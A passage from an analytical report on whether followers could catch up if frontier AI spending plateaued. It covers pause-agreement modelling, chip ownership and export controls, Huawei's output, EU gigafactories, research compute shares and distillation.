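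These measures fall well short of a plateau, and none of them limits spending on chips. If frontier compute grows 5× a year, it grows 1.2× in six weeks, so a follower that kept growing at that rate while the leader's compute stayed flat would narrow a 10× gap to 8.3×. Amodei describes the measures as experiments that Anthropic may change, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Earlier in November, a group reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*).

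A law like the one Amodei favors could do more to narrow the gap, because it would cover frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. He prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. A regulator could block a model above a threshold unless its developer had improved safety to match. Leaders would then wait at the threshold while exempt followers approached it. Followers under the same law would have to stop there too, but foreign followers could go past it.

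No agreement binds those foreign followers yet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The US and China had also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on advanced AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but neither the hotline nor the dialogue limits anyone's training.

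### Whether rivals would use the time to catch up

Critics of pacing object that Chinese developers would keep going. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Trump made a version of it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari reported in *AI slow down* (2026). La Opinión's *El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and by four at the closest. A one-year American slowdown would last longer than that average lead.

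Comparing those two numbers assumes that Chinese progress would continue at the same speed, an assumption that ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes. Chinese companies learn from American models and methods, and without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk expects that limits on American developers' compute or methods would shrink the lead but not eliminate it. If American companies kept developing models but released them later, the lead might hold or even grow.

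Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, bases his argument on compute instead. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and as AI takes over more research, compute increasingly determines how fast a country can advance. He also considers what could undermine this advantage, including a failure of export controls. China might also pool its compute when American companies can't. If four American companies split US compute equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project with all of China's.

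Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than demonstrates it. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination.

These replies make a short slowdown look acceptable. They are less convincing for a plateau of several years, because the American advantage in compute would shrink if China kept raising its spending. Amodei proposes combining restraint with controls on chip exports and on Chinese access to foreign data centres, which would lengthen the time China needs to catch up.

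### How long a mutual pause could last

If both sides stop, neither gains on the other, but each has to trust that the other has stopped. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how long an agreement to stop could hold between a leading country and a follower. In the model, both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and their stocks of chips keep growing. A country that cheats later in the pause has more computing power to cheat with, so its rival has less time to respond.

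The follower advances in two ways, through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. Its own research proceeds at speed a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining capability gap each month. If the leader stops when the gap is G, and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. Diffusion fades as the gap closes and there is less left to copy, so catching up takes longer than the follower's lag suggests. Gan starts with a six-month lag and a catch-up time of 12 months, both judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. For these numbers to fit together, diffusion has to supply about 80% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share.

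Gan then assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. After two years of mutual restraint, the capability gap is unchanged, but a follower that starts cheating needs only 5.74 months to catch up instead of 12.

In Gan's model, cheating on a pause stops being worthwhile once inspectors have about a 32% chance of catching it in time. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch the cheating country in time, its payoff falls to 1.0. At a 32% chance of being caught, its expected payoff is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is what it would get if both countries paused.

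Inspectors with less time must monitor more intensively to keep that chance at 32%. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. At the cost Gan assumes, they can afford enough monitoring only while the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up. Catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Payoff of the pause after monitoring costs | Better than a race (1.0)? |
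|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | no |

If the agreement also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, a pause becomes more valuable to both countries and lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out a pause from the start. A two-month delay in restarting development after inspectors find a violation shortens the pause to 10.9 months.

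Leaders that wait until followers have caught up in compute may find a pause harder to negotiate. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's original monitoring cost, the two countries could not sustain a pause.

The dates deserve little confidence. Gan calls the payoffs illustrative and says the values behind them aren't based on evidence. When he replaces the game's catastrophe risks with the much higher ones from his simulation of AI development, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When monitoring is just strong enough to deter cheating, 68% of attempts to cheat would still succeed. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although the leader might recover.

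The shrinking response time is more robust, because it follows from compute growing while capabilities stand still. A spending plateau would slow that growth in compute considerably. In Gan's example, the follower's potential research speed has tripled by month 18.9. If its compute grew only at the hardware rate of 1.49× a year, its potential research speed would take about five and a half years to triple. An agreement that limited chip purchases as well as training could therefore last longer.

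### Resuming once the lead shrinks

A leader can also stop holding back when a follower gets close. If it has paused training but kept buying chips, it can restart quickly with more compute than before. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes the paused leader, which doesn't restart until month 36. The leader still reaches the final capability level first, at month 39.6, because it has far more compute for research.

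A leader that has stopped expanding its data centres needs much longer to respond. Suppose it starts 10 times ahead of a follower that doubles its spending every year, and a new site takes 2.5 years to build. To avoid being overtaken, the leader has to order the site by the time its lead has shrunk to 5.7 times, ten months into the plateau. If it waits until its lead is 3 times, the follower will have almost twice its compute when the site opens. If the expansion also needs a new chip factory, which takes about 4.5 years, even ordering on the first day of the plateau would be too late. The leader could move chips from other work into one large training run in the meantime, but it could do this only once.

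The cause of the plateau also determines whether the leader can resume increasing its spending. A leader that has reached the limit of what it can finance has to find more revenue first, and one held back by a shortage has to outbid the followers for supply. A leader that stopped because returns were disappointing might change its mind if a follower began to make money at the same scale. A follower that expects the leader to resume has less reason to spend as much as the leader to catch up, because it might fall behind again when the leader's next data centre opens.

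## The companies and states that could reach frontier scale

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's operating AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Followers could in principle train on much of the rest, if they can pay for it and its owners are willing to rent or sell it.

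### Who uses the world's AI chips

The table below uses estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) to show how much compute each of the five used for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
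|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five developers together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but buyers need time to install them. If installation takes three months, 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and they used 51%. The five therefore likely used less than half of the running total, but this is not certain.

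Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own about 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024 by Epoch AI's calculation. Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all their compute from these companies and from smaller cloud providers.

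About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business. By outside estimates, Meta used around half of its AI compute in mid-2025 to choose posts and advertisements for its users. Smaller developers of language models use some of the remaining compute, as do companies that run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Models for images, biology and robotics also need chips.

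Most of this hardware could train a large model, but little of it is available. Meta is unlikely to switch off the systems that sell its advertising, and a cloud company can offer chips to a new customer only when an existing contract ends. Some chips are also poorly suited to training. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with fast memory but only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. This makes it better at answering users' questions than at training. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s.

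As long as the leaders' budgets keep rising, a shrinking share of the world's computing power will be left for everyone else. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world total roughly tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and kept growing at those relative rates, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Epoch AI considers the two companies the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026. If their spending levelled off, cloud companies with new data centres would have to find other tenants or train models themselves.

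### From chips to a training run

Suppose a follower has 100,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and trains on them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of peak speed. The run comes to

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP,

slightly less than Grok-3's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which for an H100 is about twice the 10^15 used here. That lower figure applies to 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower and more precise. A developer that trained entirely in 8 bits could therefore get up to twice as much from the same machines.

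Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, has 15 times as much computing power as a follower with 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the follower doubled its spending every year, it would match a leader with Colossus 2's hardware and a flat budget in 3.9 years, by the formula for catching up. It would reach a tenth of the leader's scale, which takes 150,000 H100-equivalents at the start of the plateau, in seven months. The comparison assumes that the leader would use the whole site for one run. That is unlikely at Colossus 2, because SpaceXAI has agreed to rent part of it to Anthropic.

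At Nesov's estimated price for a 2026 system, 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $2.3bn, 150,000 about $3.4bn, and a system as large as Colossus 2 about $34bn.

Renting is cheaper for a single run. OpenAI reportedly spent $16bn on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 0.4 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is a little under $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, so the 100-day run above would cost between $400m and $500m if a cloud company would lease that many chips for so short a time.

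### American companies behind the leaders

Meta and SpaceXAI are already close to frontier scale. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 times Meta's compute and 2.8 times SpaceXAI's. If OpenAI's budget had stopped growing then, either company could have caught up within a year and a half by doubling its own spending annually. With its Hyperion site, Meta should have hardware on the leaders' scale by January 2028, even if the leaders keep raising their budgets.

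SpaceXAI has enough chips to train at frontier scale but rents many of them out. Anthropic is paying up to $15bn a year for all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Google also rents from SpaceXAI. Evidently, a company with enough chips to train at this scale can find it more profitable to supply a competitor.

Microsoft and Amazon have made a similar choice on a larger scale. A machine the size of Colossus 2 would cost about a fifth of Microsoft's planned capital expenditure for 2026 and less than a sixth of Amazon's. Both have their own AI labs, but Epoch AI considers these much less advanced than Google's and Meta's, and it is unclear how much compute they use. Their largest AI customers are OpenAI, which rents from Microsoft, and Anthropic, which rents from Amazon. If those customers' budgets stopped growing, both companies would have more reason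 to use new chips for their own models, and they could do so faster than any start-up.

A start-up without a parent company of this kind is much further behind. OpenAI has committed about $50bn to compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. If OpenAI's spending stayed at $50bn, a start-up spending $1bn a year would have to double its spending every year for 5.6 years to match it. The start-up could still rent enough chips for two of the 100-day runs above each year, but it would have almost nothing left for experiments or for serving customers.

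### Chinese developers' budgets

The Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu AI are further behind than the American companies above. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly a little over 40% of OpenAI's $16bn, so MiniMax and Zhipu together probably spent less than $700m. Anthropic's compute spending then reportedly doubled, from about $3bn in the first quarter of 2026 to about $6bn in the second. Zhipu's chief executive has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

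China's large internet companies have far more money. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Chan contrasted Alibaba's plan to invest over $53bn in AI over three years with the roughly $80bn Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Alibaba has since spent faster, with capital expenditure up 60% in a year to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6bn) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

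Microsoft spent six times as much as Alibaba in the same quarter. If Microsoft's spending stayed flat and Alibaba's kept growing 60% a year, Alibaba would match it in 3.8 years. But US export controls limit Alibaba's ability to turn this money into compute.

### Chips and export controls

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk counted the chips that Chinese companies could use in early 2026.

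| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.10 million |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.80 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need for training and use, was almost the same. Chinese companies own far fewer chips outright. Epoch AI estimates that they own just over 5% of the world total, or about a million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled or rented chips.

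China as a whole therefore has less than twice the capacity of Colossus 2, and that capacity is divided among many companies. A national project that pooled these chips could in theory train at the leaders' scale, but it would have to combine Huawei and Nvidia chips that run different software and are in different countries.

Washington briefly eased limits on legal chip exports to China in 2026. In January it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's best chip. A rule published in the Federal Register capped shipments of such a chip to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Nvidia sold $2.4bn of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It stopped shipping them in November without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China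 despite US approval*.

Beijing has also held up imports to push its companies towards Chinese chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the chips waiting in Hong Kong would raise China's compute by about a fifth.

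Chinese companies got around US export controls on advanced chips mainly by renting. Exporters already needed a licence to ship the chips to Chinese companies' foreign branches, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security restated in May guidance (BIS, 2026), but a Chinese company could still use them over the internet in a data centre that someone else owned. On 16 November the bureau issued a rule to close this gap (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

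Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. On 750 H100s, the 100-day run above would reach 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of GPT-4's training compute, so the rule also covers computing well below frontier scale. But officials will judge applications case by case, data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, and systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

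How much the rule slows Chinese training depends on what companies use the rented chips for. ChinaTalk thought the delay in sending data between China and distant sites probably ruled out large training runs at those sites. A reader replied that delay shouldn't prevent training, and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that the rule would probably affect the training schedule for its next models, which suggests that the chips matter for training. If Chinese companies lost all their rented compute, they would have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents left. If that amount doubled every year, they would replace the loss in about eight months.

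Smuggling is harder to measure. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of a single alleged scheme worth $2.6bn. Trade data are consistent with more than $3bn of chips reaching China through Malaysia, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and meets reporting requirements.

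### Whether Huawei can fill the gap

China's own chips come mainly from Huawei. In a study of the company's plans, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's chips will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that Feith cites, puts Huawei's output at only 1–2% of American production.

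The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Between 2026 and 2028, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory supply should fall from 73-fold to 11-fold as Chinese factories catch up, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

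Huawei also plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations, for a fourfold gain by late 2028. Its manufacturer can't get the machines needed to make much smaller circuits, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package. That also raises the cost of each chip, so performance per dollar will rise less than fourfold.

If Huawei's current chip costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's delivers about 3.4 times as much peak computing power per dollar. Alibaba's budget is a sixth of Microsoft's, and if it could buy only Huawei chips, it would add about a twentieth as much compute as Microsoft each year. Even if Huawei's chips improved as fast as Nvidia's, Alibaba would need 6.4 years to catch up, instead of 3.8 with Nvidia chips.

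Chip supply is an even tighter limit than price. At $20,000 each, Huawei's entire output for 2026 would cost $30bn, about what Alibaba now spends on capital projects each year. Tencent, ByteDance and the rest of the industry want the same chips. A larger budget helps one Chinese company outbid another, but the country's supply of domestic compute grows only as fast as its factories expand.

Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and is less sure about what happens after that. These forecasts would be too pessimistic about China if spending plateaued, because they compare Huawei with an Nvidia whose sales are still rising quickly. In a plateau, the leaders' spending on Nvidia's chips would stop growing, and growing Chinese memory production would close more of the gap each year.

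### What states have funded

The European Union has the largest public programme for which details are available. In July 2026 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for the EU and its partners, asked companies for bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories". ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reports up to €10bn of public money, with €20bn or more of private investment expected to follow. Eighteen countries have signed an agreement to buy computing time together, according to Verdict.

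No consortium has won an AI gigafactory contract yet. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the organisers moved one deadline to 3 December 2026 and the other to 4 February 2027, the second because national governments needed more time to commit money. Under the original timetable, winners would be chosen in early 2027 and operations would start within 18 months, so the first machines may not run until late 2028. Most of the public money will come from an EU budget that starts in 2028.

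Each gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful of Europe's existing AI factories, the EU's smaller public computing centres. Bidders for one group of up to three projects can build in two phases. The EU would contribute up to €200m to each of these projects in the first phase and €800m in the second, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The chips will have to come from abroad, and the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

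If seven projects shared €30bn equally, each would have about €4.3bn. That would buy about 190,000 H100-equivalents at 2026 prices, assuming a euro is worth a dollar and all the money goes to hardware. This is just above the 150,000 needed for a tenth of Colossus 2, so a gigafactory could host a frontier-scale training run if one developer had nearly the whole machine for 100 days.

The programme, however, is meant to serve many users. Private consortia will run the sites, and public bodies will buy time on them for researchers, start-ups and other companies. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists frontier-scale training among the intended uses, along with adapting and running existing models. For a frontier-scale training run, governments would have to decide which developer gets most of a machine and which users wait.

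The United Arab Emirates' ability to reach frontier scale depends as much on American export policy as on money. Most advanced chips sent there need a US licence, but officials apply a presumption of approval, and some listed companies need no licence at all. The Legal 500 notes that the November rule kept these terms. A data centre in the Emirates that rents more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies still falls under the new controls. Good access to chips makes the country an attractive place to build data centres, though American tenants may be the ones training models in them.

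Saudi Arabia, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom face the same hardware prices. All five governments could afford a one-off $3.4bn for a machine a tenth the size of Colossus 2. If chips last four years, replacing them would cost roughly $850m a year. A country would also need a developer able to use the machine, and few have one. The United States and China account for nearly all estimated compute in frontier models, according to Poleg's chart in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*.

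### Whether anyone else can afford it

The following table converts the hardware discussed above into 100-day training runs. The totals for China and Huawei are upper limits, since no single developer controls that many chips.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Relative to Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s received by each of several Chinese companies | 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1/150 |
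| One gigafactory with a seventh of €30bn | 190,000 | 6.6 × 10^26 | 1/8 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 2/5 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | 3.0 × 10^27 | 3/5 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 5.2 × 10^27 | 1 |
| All compute available to China | 2.8 million | 9.7 × 10^27 | 1.9 |

Almost no company or state outside the United States and China has the money to compete. OpenAI expects to spend more on compute in 2026 than the whole European programme would spend on seven sites over several years. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can pay for much of their construction with profits from advertising, cloud services and shopping. A European or Japanese AI company would have to raise tens of billions from investors before it had comparable revenue.

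Suitable machines are also harder to get than a sufficient number of chips. A very large model has to be split across many chips that constantly exchange data, so developers want systems that link dozens of chips into one unit. Nvidia's systems link 72 chips in a rack, and Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 of its weaker chips across 16 racks. A company with thousands of older eight-chip servers may have enough total computing power for a frontier training run but still struggle to train or serve the largest models efficiently.

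A plateau would stop the price of reaching the frontier from rising, though it would not give followers more money. If the cost of a leading system keeps growing at Nesov's 2.35× a year, a machine a tenth as large as the leader's, which costs $3.4bn today, will cost $19bn in two years. A government that approved $3.4bn in 2026 and opened its data centre in 2028 would fall far short of frontier scale. If the leaders' budgets stayed flat, a machine a tenth as large as theirs would still cost $3.4bn in 2028, so slow public procurement would matter much less. Cheaper hardware would make both that machine and the leader's 2.2 times as powerful as today's.

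Matching the leaders would still cost $34bn at the start and, if chips last four years, about $8.5bn a year to keep up. The large American companies can afford that, and so could Alibaba if it could buy the chips. The EU could do it only by putting nearly all of its planned €30bn into one system.

Two thirds of that €30bn has to come from private investors. If disappointing returns caused the plateau, Europe might be left with only the €10bn of public money. That would buy about 440,000 H100-equivalents at 2026 prices, enough for two machines at a tenth of the leaders' scale but not for seven.

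## What followers need besides training compute

A follower that can pay for a frontier-scale run may still be unable to make a frontier model. Developers use most of their research compute before the final run starts, to work out what to train and how. They test ideas at several scales, generate training data and train models that they never release.

### Research compute and final runs

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of this spending that goes to final runs, defined as all the runs that produced released models. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) disclosed their research compute costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu converted the training compute of each company's models into dollars and divided it by those costs. They took OpenAI's figures from an earlier estimate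 for 2024. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% | $480m | $4.5bn |
| Z.ai, July 2024–June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% | $27m | $189m |
| MiniMax, October 2024–September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% | $32m | $109m |

The shares are rough, partly because MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5m to $51m to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

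Even so, a model costs far more to develop than its final training run. The 100-day run on 100,000 H100-equivalents described earlier would cost $400–500m to rent, about what OpenAI spent on all its final runs in 2024. If that were a follower's only final run of the year, it would need $4–5bn of research compute in total if it divided its spending as OpenAI did, or about $2bn if it divided its spending as MiniMax did.

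A follower can also match a leader's final training runs but still be far behind in research. OpenAI's final runs cost 15 times as much as MiniMax's, but its other research compute cost about 41 times as much.

In theory, followers can skip much of that other research and put a larger share of their compute into final runs, because the leaders have already found out what works. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai spent seven dollars on other research for every dollar on final runs, even though it had the leaders' publications and products to learn from. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

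### Inventing better methods

In April 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the shortfall by using their compute more efficiently. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. For each, Ho asked whether followers gain more than leaders, because a gain that both share leaves the gap unchanged.

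A follower could pass the leaders only by inventing new methods. Developers with little compute have a reason to look for ways to use less of it, and a risky idea that fails wastes less money on a small training run than on a large one. DeepSeek, for example, developed new versions of attention (the mechanism a model uses to relate words to one another) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

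DeepSeek-V3 is the strongest evidence for this route. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours, while DeepSeek used 2.8 million on inferior chips. Efficiency made up for a tenfold gap in compute, although Meta's model was not the most capable of its day. But DeepSeek published its methods, so companies with ten times its compute could use them too.

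Ho thinks the leaders are more likely to invent faster. They can afford more experiments and pay better. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI developed the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as well as scaling laws and reasoning models.

Some methods also work better at larger scale. Sanderson and colleagues measure a method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the older method would need to perform equally well. They estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and about 7 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their parts for each word. They then trained small models with and without various methods. The methods that help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The methods that help mainly at large scale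 made the smallest models worse, so a developer that could run only small tests might have rejected them.

This handicap matters less for the followers considered here. Sanderson and colleagues put the main benefits of mixture-of-experts models above 10^23 FLOP, and a follower training at 10^26 FLOP uses a thousand times that much compute. It would miss only the methods whose advantages first appear at scales between its own and the leader's.

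### Copying the leaders' methods

Methods spread through papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Sometimes followers need only know that something is possible. After Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes with unprecedented accuracy, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not the training details. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and by Ho's estimate it used about half as much compute.

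Reasoning models spread at a similar speed. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024, and several developers followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement, which, if true, means that leaders copy faster than followers do.

Copying helps followers less than these examples suggest, because leaders also read followers' papers and can examine their open-weight models, and researchers move in both directions. Even a follower that understands a new method immediately still has to train a model with it. If training takes three months, the leader's compute grows 1.5-fold in that time on the old trend, but only 1.1-fold in a spending plateau.

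Ho also cites economic research in which a firm's market value rose by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. He admits that this is hard to compare with a difference in compute, but an effect of that size would not make up for a tenfold gap.

### Distillation

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, favours followers more clearly. Leaders use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to distil.

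DeepSeek showed how much distillation can transfer by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. The examples came to around 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, while a full training run uses trillions. The table gives the results on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (a broader set of mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

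| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH, but it keeps little more than a third on AIME. The savings in compute also vary widely, from several-fold on GPQA to a hundredfold or more on MATH, so an estimate based on a single benchmark depends heavily on which one is used.

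Ho guesses from patchy evidence on broader sets of tests that distillation reduces the compute needed for a wide range of abilities several-fold, but not tenfold. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of their training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than the models they come from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, though the mini models recall fewer facts. A follower would also have to do its own reinforcement learning, because models learn to reason in many settings partly from their own mistakes.

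He concludes overall that followers can narrow a tenfold gap severalfold but not close it. Suppose distillation is worth a factor of three. A 10× gap then works like a 3.3× gap, and a follower that doubles its spending every year makes up the rest in 1.7 years instead of 3.3. But distillation stops helping as the follower approaches the model it is learning from, and to get further it needs the research programme it had been able to skip.

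How much followers already depend on distillation is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Ho estimates that MiniMax's exchanges alone could amount to 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1.

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September, saying in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation is the core of six Chinese developers' strategy and cuts their costs and development times. OpenAI accused Moonshot of the practice later that month, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). Moonshot has denied building its models this way. The accusers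 are competitors or the competitors' government, and they have not published the account records that would let outsiders check their claims.

### How far behind followers have been

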